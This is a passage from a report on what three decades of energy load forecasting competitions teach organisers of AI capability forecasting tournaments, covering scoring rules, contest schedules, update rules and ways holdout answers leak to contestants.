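# What load forecasting competitions teach about running AI capability forecasting tournaments

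## Energy forecasting competitions and tournaments on AI progress

In a forecasting competition, an organiser gives every entrant the same historical data and task, then ranks them by how close their predictions come to the actual outcomes. Energy researchers have run these competitions since 1993. Most concern load, the demand for electricity on a network, which operators usually measure hourly. Others concern the energy use of buildings or the output of wind and solar farms. Load matters because operators must schedule power stations ahead of time, and a more accurate forecast lets them keep less generation in reserve.

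Energy forecasting competitions make it easier to compare methods. Researchers had tested their methods on different data over different periods, and many never published the data, so readers could not tell whether the method that won in one paper would win elsewhere. *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell et al., 2022) gives this as the reason for putting rival methods on one platform. *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* (Browell, van der Meer et al., 2025) adds that researchers may leak the answers into their own tests, accidentally or deliberately, and that a third-party host can keep the comparison fair.

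In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) complain that public debate about AI is full of bold claims but seldom produces forecasts precise enough for events to prove them wrong. Since 2022, researchers have tried to fix this by running forecasting tournaments. Organisers of energy forecasting competitions have three decades of practice and have documented their mistakes as well as their winners. How much of their experience applies to AI tournaments depends on how similar the two kinds of contest are.

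### One hour of load

In 2021, a technical committee led by Mostafa Farrokhabadi of the Canadian company BluWave-ai ran a contest to forecast the total load of one metropolitan utility. The IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, supported the contest. The hour that began at 6 p.m. on 18 January 2021 shows how the contest worked.

Entrants had nearly four years of hourly loads, records of temperature, cloud, humidity, air pressure and wind, and a weather forecast for 18 January. The last load they could see was from 8 a.m. on 17 January, 34 hours before 6 p.m. on the 18th. Each team submitted one number for each hour of the 18th. The committee withheld the loads that the utility had recorded and compared the submissions with them after the deadline. A holdout is the set of outcomes that organisers withhold from contestants and use to score them.

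Suppose, with invented figures, that the recorded load in one hour was 1,200 megawatts. Team A forecast 1,240 and Team B forecast 1,140, so their errors were 40 and 60, and Team A did better. One hour is too little to rank the teams, so the committee ranked them by the average size of each team's errors over 720 hours (30 days).

Whether 40 megawatts is a good error depends on how hard the hour was to predict. Organisers therefore publish a simple reference forecast that entrants must beat. In 2021 the committee used the load from the most recent complete day of the same type. If that rule gave 1,280 megawatts, its error was 80 megawatts, and Team A's error was half that. A forecast's skill score is the fraction by which it reduces the reference forecast's error, here 50% for Team A and 25% for Team B. In practice organisers calculate it from errors averaged over the whole contest.

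Energy papers call the reference forecast a "benchmark", as in Tao's Vanilla Benchmark, a regression on trend, calendar and temperature that several contests have used. AI researchers use the word for a standard test on which they compare AI systems. "It beat the benchmark" can therefore mean that a forecast improved on a simple rule or that an AI system did well on a test. Except in proper names, this report uses "reference forecast" for the first meaning and "AI benchmark" for the second.

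Team A's single number doesn't show how sure the team was. Since 2014 many organisers of energy competitions have asked instead for quantile forecasts, which are values that the forecaster expects the outcome to stay below with a stated probability. Team A might give 1,130 megawatts for 10% and 1,350 for 90%, implying an 80% chance that the load falls between them. Organisers mostly score such forecasts with the pinball loss, which is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best score on average by reporting what they believe. AI tournaments also need a proper scoring rule, because their entrants often give the probability of an event.

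Averaging Team A's and Team B's forecasts for this hour gives 1,190, which is off by only 10 because one team was too high and the other too low. A forecast that combines several others in this way is called an ensemble. If both teams had been too high, the average would also have been too high, with an error between theirs.

### The energy contests, 1993 to 2024

ASHRAE, an American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, sponsored the first contest. *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (Miller, Arjunan and colleagues, 2020) recounts that in 1993 Jeff Haberl and Jan Kreider sent more than 150 participants four months of hourly readings from a single institutional building: electricity, hot water and chilled water. Contestants predicted the following two months and mailed in their entries. For the second contest, in 1994, Haberl and Sabaratnan Thamilseran removed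 parts of the data from two buildings that had recently had energy-saving refits and asked contestants to fill the gaps. Four of the 47 submissions met all the requirements.

ASHRAE returned to the format in 2019 on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. The contest drew 4,370 people in 3,614 teams and used data from 2,380 meters in 1,448 buildings. Contestants received the readings for 2016 and predicted those for 2017 and 2018. While the contest ran, Kaggle scored entries on the 2017 readings and showed the results on a public leaderboard. It awarded prizes based on a private leaderboard, which it computed from 2018 readings and kept hidden until the end.

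The 2019 organisers also gave entrants the actual weather for all three years. This made the task ex post, because entrants used information from the period they were predicting. An ex ante forecast uses only what the forecaster could have known before the event. Actual weather was the right input for the organisers' purpose, which was to estimate how much energy a refitted building would have used without its refit. But a low error on such a task does not show how well the same method would forecast next week's energy use.

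In 2001 EUNITE, a European research network on intelligent technologies, held a contest to forecast the highest load on each day of January 1999 in eastern Slovakia. Fifty-six competitors from 21 countries registered. The organisers supplied two years of half-hourly load, four years of daily temperature and a list of holidays. *Load Forecasting Using Support Vector Machines*, by Chen, Chang and Lin, describes their winning entry, which did not use temperature.

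The best-known energy forecasting series is the Global Energy Forecasting Competition (GEFCom), which Tao Hong, a specialist in load forecasting, organised with several collaborators. The IEEE's working group on energy forecasting ran the 2012 edition on Kaggle. One track covered the load of a network and its parts, and the other covered wind power. The organisers' post *Congratulations, GEFCom2012 Contestants!* (2012) lists 107 teams and 1,010 entries for load, and 134 teams and 1,397 entries for wind. Ben Taieb and Hyndman, who came fifth in the load track, reported 105 teams in that track.

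GEFCom2014 moved the series to probabilistic forecasts. It had four tracks (load, price, wind and solar) and drew 581 participants from 61 countries, according to *Probabilistic energy forecasting* (Hong, Pinson and colleagues, 2016). In 2017 the organisers went back to load alone, with quantile forecasts for the zones of New England and for the region as a whole. The announcement, *GEFCom2017*, set out a three-month qualifying match followed by a one-month final. The qualifying match had rolling rounds, in which contestants forecast the coming month and then did so again as new data arrived. More than 300 people from over 30 countries entered the competition, which *Global energy forecasting competition 2017* (Hong, Xie and Black, 2019) describes as the first of the series with real-time ex ante forecasts; contestants in earlier GEFComs had predicted periods that were already over.

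The COVID-19 pandemic prompted the 2021 contest, the source of the worked example. Shutdowns had changed how much electricity cities used and when they used it, so models trained on earlier years became unreliable. Farrokhabadi and his committee set daily deadlines for 30 days and released the latest loads after each one. Of 239 people or teams who registered, 37 entered the scored period and 20 finished.

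Hong and Shreyashi Shukla ran the BigDEAL Challenge, named after Hong's university laboratory, in 2022. It drew 121 contestants from 27 countries in 78 teams (Hong and Shukla, 2022, *BigDEAL Challenge 2022 Qualifying Match Results*). In the qualifying match, the teams predicted a utility's load for every hour of 2007 and the size and timing of each day's peak. The 14 teams that beat the organisers' stronger reference forecast went through to the final. The qualifying match was ex post, since the teams had the actual temperatures of 2007, while the final was ex ante, since they had only day-ahead temperature forecasts, which the organisers released two months at a time over six rounds (*Electricity Load and Peak Forecasting*, 2023).

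HEFTcom, the most recent contest in this series, was about electricity supply. Another IEEE working group ran it in 2024, with sponsorship from the wind developer Ørsted and the forecasting company rebase.energy. Entrants forecast the combined output of the Hornsea 1 wind farm, off the English coast, and the solar panels of East England, and also placed simulated bids in the electricity market. Each day for three months, they submitted nine quantiles for every half-hour of the following day. Because those half-hours were in the future, nobody could look up the answers. Several of the other contests had problems with leakage, in which contestants get information about the outcomes that they aren't supposed to have.

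These participation figures are hard to compare because some organisers counted registrations, some counted teams and some counted people, and far fewer can finish than sign up. For HEFTcom, more than 170 teams registered, 66 submitted at least once and 24 finished. According to Browell and colleagues, most of those who left did so after a poor start, so the final table leaves out many teams that started badly.

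### People who forecast AI, and AI systems that forecast the world

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was the first large tournament to put questions about AI risk to a selected group of forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute convened 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments because it wanted to know whether the two groups could change each other's minds about long-term dangers to humanity.

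The same institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which began surveying in the summer of 2025 and published its first full report that November. Murphy and colleagues describe a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and other fields who submit forecasts every month. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer, so their forecasts can be compared with the experts'.

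The questions vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a round on when artificial general intelligence will arrive, how AI will have affected society by 2040, and how fast the length of tasks AI systems can complete will grow, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later round on cybercrime losses, democratic decline, and the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Panellists also forecast when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model.

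The outcome of that last question is harder to settle than the outcome of a load forecast, because somebody has to decide whether a particular government order counts as restricting a release. A meter records the load at 6 p.m., and only a faulty reading leaves anything to argue about. Deciding the outcome of a tournament question is called resolution, and the organisers have to provide for it when they write the question.

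In other contests AI systems do the forecasting, and the questions can be about anything. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 1,000 questions that software writes and regularly replaces. Every question concerns an event that has not yet happened when the AI systems answer, which removes the most obvious way for answers to leak. The researchers also put 200 randomly chosen questions to expert forecasters and the general public. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) reports that by July 2026 the best AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on this test. A year earlier, he had thought they were well short of that level.

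Metaculus, a website where the public posts forecasts, runs the other large contest of this sort, which it renamed from the AI Forecasting Benchmark to FutureEval in February 2026. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, the company ranks AI models that all receive the same instructions, and every four months it holds a tournament in which outside developers' forecasting bots compete for a $50,000 prize pool. A team of proven human forecasters, called Pros, answers some of the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the ten Pros outscored a team of the ten best bots by a margin too small to distinguish from chance.

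Tournaments in which people forecast AI progress stand to gain from the record of energy forecasting competitions. ForecastBench and FutureEval, which test AI models' forecasts of world events, provide evidence on design because their organisers have already had to deal with leakage, scoring and reference forecasts. The distinction between forecasting AI and forecasting with AI is becoming less clear. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which an ensemble of AI models forecasts catastrophic risks, including some from AI.

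### How many outcomes there are to score

The two fields differ most in the number of outcomes. The table gives this number for each contest where it can be calculated from the organisers' figures.

| Contest | What the organisers scored | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| EUNITE 2001 | Highest load on each day of one month | 31 |
| IEEE post-COVID contest 2021 | Hourly load of one city over 30 days | 720 |
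| HEFTcom 2024 | Half-hourly wind and solar output over 90 days | About 4,320 |
| BigDEAL 2022, qualifying match | Hourly load of one utility over a year | 8,760 |
| ASHRAE 2019 | Hourly readings of 2,380 meters over two years | Over 41 million |
| XPT 2022 | Near-term questions that resolved by mid-2025 | 38 |
| FutureEval, a 2026 season | Questions that both Pros and bots answered | 99 |
| ForecastBench 2024 | Questions that both humans and AI systems answered | 200 |

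Every energy contest except EUNITE scored at least hundreds of outcomes. The XPT, the tournament closest to this report's subject, had 38 after nearly three years, and only some of those concerned AI, since the tournament also covered climate, nuclear war and pandemics. Having many forecasters does not make up for having few outcomes. If all 169 participants had answered all 38 questions, they would have made more than 6,000 forecasts, but these would still have depended on the same 38 events.

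The number of forecasts matters because luck averages out slowly. If errors were independent, the chance variation in an average of 720 errors would be a little under a quarter of that in an average of 38. A gap between two forecasters that stands out clearly over 720 forecasts could easily be noise over 38.

Errors in load forecasts are not independent, though, so the raw counts overstate how much evidence the energy contests provide. An unexpectedly cold evening that causes a forecast error at 6 p.m. will probably cause one at 7 p.m. too. For this reason, Farrokhabadi and colleagues treated whole days as the unit when they examined how much chance could have affected their ranking. If every error within a day were identical, their 720 hours would carry no more information than 30 separate outcomes, which is fewer than the XPT had. The real figure is surely higher than 30 but well below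 720. AI questions have the same problem because one year of surprisingly fast progress can make a whole batch of forecasts wrong at once. In the XPT, both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress.

Unlike an AI tournament, a load forecasting contest repeats the same question for each new hour. Entrants in 2021 had about 33,600 past outcomes to learn from before the first deadline and received 24 more each day. Someone who forecasts when a government will restrict an AI model has hardly any past cases to learn from and may wait years to find out whether the forecast was right. ForecastBench has a larger number of questions because software writes them, which works best when a data source will later supply the answer. Many of the questions people most want answered about AI have no such source.

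A table of ranks can easily mislead when there are few outcomes and forecast errors are correlated. A leaderboard artifact is a difference in rank caused by the contest's set-up or by chance rather than by forecasting skill. The set-up alone can produce one. In the 2021 contest, when a team missed a deadline, the organisers filled the gap with the reference forecast, which was better than many teams' own forecasts, so a weak team could improve its average by missing a deadline.

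## When the forecast period falls and how often forecasters submit

A contest's schedule can also distort its ranking. Organisers choose which period contestants must predict, how recent the data are at the deadline, and whether contestants can resubmit after seeing a score. Tao Hong and his collaborators changed all three between GEFCom2012 and GEFCom2017, and made the biggest changes because the 2012 contest had turned out to measure something other than forecasting.

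### Filling gaps in 2012

The load track of GEFCom2012 covered 20 zones of an American utility. Contestants had hourly loads from January 2004 to June 2008, except for eight weeks that the organisers had removed. They had to predict those eight weeks and the week right after the record ended. The organisers supplied actual temperatures for the eight missing weeks but not for the final one, so contestants had to forecast that week's weather as well.

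Filling a gap in load data is easier than forecasting because the loads after the gap are visible. If a factory closes during a missing week and load falls by 5%, anyone who can see the following week knows about the fall and only has to guess which day it happened. A forecaster at the start of the week doesn't know that anything will close.

In *A gradient boosting approach to the Kaggle load forecasting competition*, Ben Taieb and Hyndman (2014) fitted two models for each gap, one running forward from the data before it and the other running backward from the data after it. They then blended the two, expecting the forward model to do better early in the week and the backward model to do better late. They pointed out that nobody could do this in real operations. Nedellec, Cugliari and Goude (2014), in *GEFCom2012*, write that their French team, tololo, did something similar, training the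 short-term part of their model on the two weeks before each gap and the two weeks after it. For the ninth week they had to use only the four weeks before.

Unlimited submissions made the problem worse. Going by the totals in *Congratulations, GEFCom2012 Contestants!*, the average load team submitted more than nine times. Kaggle scored the public leaderboard on a random 25% of the outcomes and the private one on the other 75%. Because Kaggle drew the 25% at random and not from the earliest hours, a team could get feedback on the sixth day of a week while it was still revising its forecast for the seventh. Hong objected that someone forecasting seven days ahead can't check the forecast against the load six days ahead.

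Tololo's team reported trying several ways of forecasting the ninth week's temperatures. They submitted each one with the same predictions for the eight gaps, so any difference in the score came from the ninth week, and they kept the one with the best public score. In effect, they were using the leaderboard to measure loads that, for a real forecaster, would still have been in the future. After comparing their public and private scores, Nedellec and colleagues thought they had overfitted, meaning that they had tuned their choice to quirks of the public hours that didn't recur in the private ones.

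Hong has given two accounts of which entry counted. In one, each team selected a single entry for the private leaderboard. In the other, Kaggle took the team's best score. Under the second rule, a team with twenty entries gets twenty chances at a good score, whereas under the first it has to choose one entry before seeing the private scores. Tololo's habit of choosing by public score fits the first account better, but doesn't prove it.

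Hong later said that the contest had been closer to data mining than to forecasting. Data mining means looking for patterns in a large data set, and the order of the data often doesn't matter, so an analyst can test a model on randomly hidden pieces. Tololo did this when it checked its model by hiding one random week from each month of 2007. This is a sensible way to test gap-filling but a poor way to test forecasting, because the model can learn from what happened after each hidden week. In one of the 20 zones, load jumped sharply in 2008. A model that has seen data from both sides of such a jump will seem much more accurate than it would have been if used before the jump.

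### One scored entry a week in 2014

For GEFCom2014, the organisers moved to another platform, CrowdANALYTIX, and ordered everything chronologically, so the training data always ended before the forecast period began. Teams could still submit several entries, but only the first counted, so they gained nothing by submitting variations and watching the score.

The load track had fifteen weekly rounds, of which twelve counted. Contestants started with 69 months of hourly load data and received more before each new round. *A hybrid model of kernel density estimation and quantile regression for GEFCom2014* (2016) describes one of the winning entries, which gave 99 quantiles for every hour of the following month, or about 71,000 numbers for a 30-day month.

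Contestants still got feedback on each forecast, but only after they could no longer change it. A team that had underestimated one month could fix its model for the next. With rolling rounds, organisers can therefore see whether forecasters learn from their mistakes, which they can't see with a single deadline. Because the months being forecast were already over, each week of the contest could cover about a month of load, so twelve weeks tested the entrants on about a year of changing seasons.

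The organisers had planned to combine scores from the twelve weekly rounds using a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out extreme scores. After the last round, Hong instead drew up a provisional leaderboard in which the weights rose steadily, so that the twelfth week counted twelve times as much as the first. He wanted to favour teams that improved and to reduce the effect of missing and faulty entries in the early weeks. Both aims are reasonable, but the last three weeks then carried 42% of the total weight, and teams learned this only after the competition had ended. A team that tried its riskiest idea in week eleven might have chosen differently if it had known.

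### Real months in 2017

In the 2017 competition, teams forecast months that hadn't happened yet. The IEEE Working Group on Energy Forecasting ran the qualifying match in two tracks, one limited to load, temperature and calendar data from named sources and the other open to any data teams found. The table combines the dates in Hong's *Instructions for GEFCom2017 Qualifying Match* (2016) with the New England grid operator's usual schedule of publishing each month's loads in the first half of the next month.

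| Round | Deadline | Month to forecast | Latest full month of load data | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 December 2016 | January | November | 1 |
| 2 | 31 December 2016 | February | November | 1 |
| 3 | 15 January 2017 | February | December | 1 |
| 4 | 31 January 2017 | March | December | 1 |
| 5 | 14 February 2017 | March | January | 1 |
| 6 | 28 February 2017 | April | January | 2 |

Teams forecast February and March twice, the second time with an extra month of data. When contestants asked why, Hong answered that nobody knew how much the extra data would help, that he wanted the later rounds to count for more, and that a team too busy for round 3 could resend its round 2 forecast. Round 6 had double weight, so April, like February and March, counted twice as much as January.

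Having teams forecast the same month in two rounds is probably the most useful idea in the GEFCom series for people who run AI tournaments. Any improvement between the rounds comes from newer information or more work, not from an easier target. If teams forecast a different month each time, it is hard to tell whether a better score in round 3 reflects learning or mild weather.

The 2017 results also show that the lead time, the time between the deadline and the event, affects which methods do well. Temperature drives electricity demand, and Ben Taieb and Hyndman used it as a main predictor in 2012, when contestants had actual temperatures for the eight gaps. Ziel (2018), in *Quantile Regression for Qualifying Match of GEFCom2017 Probabilistic Load Forecasting*, used temperature only to steady his estimate of the long-term trend, because he considered weather forecasts for several weeks ahead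 too inaccurate to be worth much. He came second in the open-data track and fourth in the restricted one, in a match with about 100 teams. That is only one entrant, but a method that made so little use of temperature would probably not have done so well at forecasting the next day.

When forecasts cover future months, organizers have to wait for the outcomes before they can score them. The last outcomes came in at the end of April, two months after the final deadline, and the qualifying match scored only four different months, compared with about twelve in the 2014 contest. Hong and colleagues call this contest the longest in the series.

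### Replayed and live contests

GEFCom2014 was a replayed contest in which the organisers released old data in stages, as though the events were still unfolding. GEFCom2017's qualifying match was live, so nobody knew the outcomes at the deadline. The two formats can look almost identical to contestants, because both have regular deadlines with new data released between them.

The 2021 post-COVID contest replayed past data in daily rounds. The organisers released data daily from 15 March to 13 April, but entrants forecast the loads of 18 January to 16 February, eight weeks earlier. Because of this delay, the organisers could check the data beforehand and release each day's true loads as soon as the entries were in.

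Daily data releases let teams in the 2021 competition use yesterday's load to predict tomorrow's, which was impossible in the GEFComs because the data arrived in blocks. Farrokhabadi and colleagues report that every team whose method they summarised used the most recent days to retrain or update its models. The winners, Joseph de Vilmarest and Yannig Goude, combined many models and kept adjusting the mixture to favour those that had recently done best. In 2012, Goude was on the team tololo, which trained on data from after each gap because of the contest's calendar.

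In a replay, the outcomes are already known, and contestants may be able to find them online. The organisers also have to reconstruct what people knew at the time. In 2021 they supplied the original weather forecasts as well as the actual weather, because contestants given only the actual temperatures would have had information that forecasters lacked at the time.

HEFTcom was live, with a deadline at 09:20 UTC each day, so its organisers could let teams use any data they liked. Several of the leading teams bought or collected extra weather forecasts. The winning team, SVK, estimated from tests on 2023 data that one additional source improved its score by 8%. Browell and colleagues write that the live format also made teams deal with problems that academic studies leave out.

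On 19 January 2024, a fault in the export cable of the Hornsea 1 wind farm reduced the power it could deliver. The farm's operator reported the fault publicly, but neither the organisers nor the contestants were watching the channel it used. The organisers started the contest on 1 February and restarted it nearly three weeks later, after somebody noticed the fault. Their reference forecast took no account of the fault and did extremely badly. On 23 March, the farm shut down for seven hours because electricity prices had gone negative, which no team had predicted. A cleaned historical data set might well have left out both events, which professional forecasters have to deal with.

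A live contest also takes sustained work from teams. HEFTcom required a submission on each of 90 consecutive days, although teams could automate them. Among the top 15 finishers, nine missed none and only one missed two. Browell and his co-organisers thought that splitting a contest into several rounds with separate prizes might keep more people interested after a poor start. The team BridgeForCast, for example, was 13th after one month and had the best record over the next two, but finished fifth because its early scores still counted. The organisers also warned that each round would have to be long enough for its ranking to reflect skill and not luck, which makes the whole contest longer.

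Organisers of tournaments on AI progress can't really replay past periods, because people can't forecast the AI of two years ago as though they hadn't lived through the time since. Researchers who test AI systems have tried replays, using questions whose answers became known only after a model's training data ended. Karger and colleagues rejected this approach for ForecastBench, partly because the stated end of a model's training data can be wrong and later training can add newer knowledge. So a tournament on AI progress has to be live. GEFCom2014 covered about twelve months of outcomes in twelve weeks, but an AI tournament would need about twelve months to do the same.

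### Deadlines and updates in AI tournaments

A fixed deadline matters more for AI questions than for load forecasts. If a company releases a strong new model at noon, someone who forecasts that evening knows much more than someone who forecast in the morning. On a site where people can forecast whenever they like, the difference in their scores will look like skill. With a shared deadline, everyone has the chance to see the same news before forecasting.

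The ForecastBench team produces each question set ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people. Developers of AI systems get their 1,000 questions only 24 hours before the deadline, which is too little time for a person to answer them by hand. People and AI systems therefore have the same due date and much the same news available. For questions generated from data series, such as the number of protests in a country, the team asks for eight forecasts at once, for dates between seven days and ten years ahead, and scores each when its date arrives. Forecasters cannot revise their answers, so they have to wait for the next set, which comes out every two weeks, to use newer information.

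The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also has regular deadlines, but it differs from a rolling contest because each monthly wave has its own theme. The first three covered general AI progress, scientific discovery and social impact. The fourth, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, covered AI's effect on AI research. The panel did not update a forecast from the first wave, made the previous summer, until the eighth, which the institute published in June 2026. Asking different questions every month shows what people think about many subjects, but it shows little about how well they revise their views, because that requires asking the same question again.

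Repeating questions leaves experts less time for new ones. Murphy and colleagues report that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey in the early waves. The GEFCom2017 approach would limit the time needed by asking an important question two or three times at planned dates and letting a busy panellist resubmit the earlier answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey, which is long enough to ask a twelve-month question several times and see how it turns out.

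Organisers who allow updates have to decide which forecast to score. Suppose a tournament with five rounds asks in January for the highest score that any AI system will have achieved on an AI benchmark by 31 December. The best score is 30% on 1 January and 80% at the end of the year. Ruth expects fast progress from the start. Omar watches the published results and forecasts a little above the latest one. Lise joins in October. The table gives their forecasts, all invented, with the error in percentage points in brackets.

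| Round | Best score so far | Ruth | Omar | Lise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 30 | 60 (20) | 40 (40) | none |
| 1 April | 38 | 66 (14) | 50 (30) | none |
| 1 July | 52 | 72 (8) | 64 (16) | none |
| 1 October | 70 | 77 (3) | 78 (2) | 75 (5) |
| 1 December | 76 | 79 (1) | 80 (0) | 78 (2) |

If only the last forecast counts, Omar wins with an error of 0, and Ruth gets no credit for being 20 points closer than he was in January, when a warning would have been most useful. If the organisers average each person's errors over the forecasts they submitted, Lise wins with 3.5 points, against 9.2 for Ruth and 17.6 for Omar. She was the least accurate of the three on both dates when she forecast, and she wins only because she skipped the hard months.

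Scoring the first forecast doesn't help either. Lise's first forecast was off by 5 points and Ruth's by 20, because Lise made hers nine months after Ruth. The first-entry rule worked in GEFCom2014 because all teams had the same deadline for their first entry in each round. An AI tournament that uses the rule needs to close entry to each question on a fixed date.

A time-weighted score treats each forecast as standing until the forecaster replaces it, and averages the error over all the days the question is open. That gives Ruth 11.1 and Omar 21.8, which credits Ruth for being roughly right early on. But it gives Lise 4.0 if the organisers count only the three months in which she had a forecast, so they have to fill in the empty months. Energy organisers have used the reference forecast for this. If the reference forecast is that the best score will not change, Lise's average rises to 31.0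 and she comes last. Weighting the rounds 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, in the manner of Hong's 2014 leaderboard, would shrink Ruth's lead over Omar from 8.4 points under equal weights to 4.5.

Each of these rules reduces two different abilities to one number. Ranking the forecasters separately at each lead time shows both. Ruth was the best twelve, nine and six months ahead, Omar was the best at three months and one month, and Lise came last both times she took part. Ruth's forecasts are therefore the better guide for someone planning a year ahead, and Omar's for someone who wants to know where things will stand at New Year. If the organisers want a combined score, it is fairer to average skill scores, as the GEFCom2017 organisers did within each round. Over the rounds they entered, Ruth's average is 69%, Omar's 54% and Lise's 50%.

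Ruth might also be an optimist who forecast in a year of fast progress. Her five errors all depend on one final score, and in a slow year the same optimism would have put her last. The ranking at each lead time is informative only if it covers many questions, including some where progress was slower than expected.

That limits how far ahead a tournament can usefully look. Energy organisers choose lead times to match the decisions that forecasts inform. Grid operators and traders make commitments a day ahead, so many contests ask for day-ahead forecasts. Decisions about AI take longer, and a forecast that becomes accurate three weeks before a dangerous capability arrives is of little use to a legislature. But long lead times produce few outcomes. If organisers open a new twelve-month question every month, they will have 13 outcomes after two years, and neighbouring questions will share eleven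 of their twelve months, so the results will reflect only about two separate years of AI progress. Over the same two years, three-month questions would produce 22 outcomes spread over eight separate quarters, and questions about 2040 would produce none.

The sensible compromise is to ask about the same quantity three and twelve months ahead and publish the two rankings side by side. The three-month ranking gives forecasters some feedback within the first half-year. The organisers would have to check whether it also identifies the people to trust on the twelve-month questions, because in the invented example the best forecaster at three months was off by 40 points in January.

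## Ways the answers leak to contestants

Fixed deadlines and a well-chosen forecast period don't help if contestants can already get the outcomes. In ASHRAE's 2019 contest, the Great Energy Predictor III, contestants could download part of the holdout data from the internet, and the organisers knew it.

### Meter readings that were already online

The contest's readings came from 16 sites, most of them universities. Contestants trained on the 2016 readings, while the public leaderboard used those from 2017 and the private one used those from 2018.

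The organisers had trouble collecting enough data. They asked for donors at ASHRAE's winter meeting in January 2019, but most of the data sets came from the technical team's personal contacts or from public sources online, according to Miller and colleagues. The organisers kept the sites with public readings out of the 2018 scores, so that only unpublished data would decide who won. They left those sites in the 2017 scores and did not tell the contestants, although they expected some to find out. Teams could use outside data if they posted free access to it on the contest forum before 12 December, a week before the contest closed.

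Contestants soon found many of the data sets, described them on the forum as leaks, and shared code for downloading them. They complained that using the readings was unfair and that the public leaderboard had become less useful. A team could have ranked near the top because of a good model or because it had the answers.

All five winning entries were ensembles, and several of the winners used the readings to weight their component models, which is subtler than copying the readings. Weights chosen on 2016 data can favour models that fit the quirks of 2016, whereas the 2017 readings show which models predict well in a year outside their training data. The table gives each winner's error on the 2018 data (lower is better), their rank on the public leaderboard, and how they used the public readings according to the organisers.

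| Prize | Team | Error on 2018 | Public rank | Use of the public readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Motoki and Yamashita | 1.231 | 14 | Trained models on them |
| 2 | Rao, Isakin, Zang and Knaub | 1.232 | 12 | None reported |
| 3 | Capdepon | 1.234 | 44 | Helped to set weights |
| 4 | Yang | 1.235 | 48 | Set weights |
| 5 | Sano, Tomioka and Kobayashi | 1.237 | 23 | Set weights |

The practice seems to have been common among strong teams. *Gradient boosting machines and careful pre-processing work best* (Miller, Hao and Fu, 2022), which surveyed contestants mostly from the top 5%, treats checking a solution against the leaked readings as a normal part of validation. Using the readings probably didn't decide first place, because the runners-up reported no use of them and finished 0.001 behind. But only half a percent separated first from fifth, so a small gain from better weights could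 have changed who won the smaller prizes.

One leak reached the data that decided the contest. The operators of one site believed its readings were private, but contestants found an API (an interface through which software can request data) that gave them out. Late in the contest, the organisers moved the site from the private leaderboard to the public one.

The organisers defended their design by arguing that the final scores included no public data and that contestants had shared everything they discovered, so nobody had an unfair advantage. The first claim holds as long as no other site had an API that contestants kept quiet about. The second is weaker, because the rules let a team keep a discovery to itself for most of the contest, and the organisers could only know what teams had posted. Miller and colleagues still advise future organisers to keep public data out of even the public leaderboard,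 because the frustration outweighed the benefit, and to tell contestants at the start if they do include any.

The operators of the site with the API answered honestly but wrongly when asked whether their data were public. Organisers could avoid this problem cheaply by paying someone to search for the holdout data before the contest opens.

### Other leaks in energy data

Published outcomes are the most obvious leak. Inputs can also reveal something about the outcome, as the actual weather does in an ex post contest. Revised records can contain information from after their original date. In 2002 the energy company Enron drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer hold the original figures. A trading model tested on "1999 earnings" from one of those databases would be using information from 2002.

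Overlapping data sets can leak answers without contestants noticing. In autumn 2015 Tao Hong ran a class competition that outsiders could join, and he later released its data as GEFCom2014-E. He had built the data set from the records of ISO New England, the region's grid operator, and he warned researchers not to use the two together if they wanted to validate a method on independent sources. Someone who missed the warning could tune a method on one set, test it on the other and take a good result as confirmation, even though the method had been tuned on many of the same hours. GEFCom2017 also used New England loads, so contests with different names may share data.

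Contestants can also extract outcomes from a leaderboard by submitting repeatedly, as tololo did on a small scale in 2012. In the extreme case this gives exact answers. Suppose a leaderboard shows the mean squared error over *n* hours. A team submits a full set of forecasts with the value *a* for one hour, then resubmits it with only that value changed to *b*. If the two scores are *A* and *B*, the actual load in that hour is

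(*a* + *b*)/2 + *n*(*A* − *B*) / 2(*b* − *a*).

If a contestant changes one of 100 hourly forecasts from 1,200 to 1,300 megawatts and the score falls by 20, the formula gives an actual load of 1,250 + 10 = 1,260 megawatts. The contestant can then work out the load for each further hour with one more submission.

ASHRAE's contest based its 2017 score on about 20 million readings, so changing the forecast for one of them would have made no visible difference, and Kaggle allowed each team only two entries a day. A team could still have raised its forecasts for a whole site by 10% to see whether its score improved. The organisers of GEFCom2014 guarded against this more firmly by counting only the first entry in each round.

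HEFTcom's organisers ran a live contest with no limits on data. Browell and colleagues write that this made both accidental and deliberate leakage impossible, and they are right about leakage of the outcomes themselves. The format also made finding information part of the skill. After a cable fault at the Hornsea 1 wind farm, the winning team, SVK, capped its forecasts at the capacity given in the official outage notices. The farm's operators published 64 of these notices by the end of the contest.

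Those notices exist because a European regulation requires companies in the wholesale energy market to publish information on the availability of their plants. Without it, only the farm's engineers would have known about the fault. The regulation is partly why HEFTcom could safely let contestants use any data.

### Testing AI systems on past events

HEFTcom took three months to produce a ranking. Researchers who have built an AI forecaster usually want an answer sooner, so they backtest it by asking about events that are already over and trying to restrict it to what people knew at the time. Organisers of tournaments on AI progress will often have only backtest scores when they decide whether to admit an AI system or how much to trust an ensemble of them.

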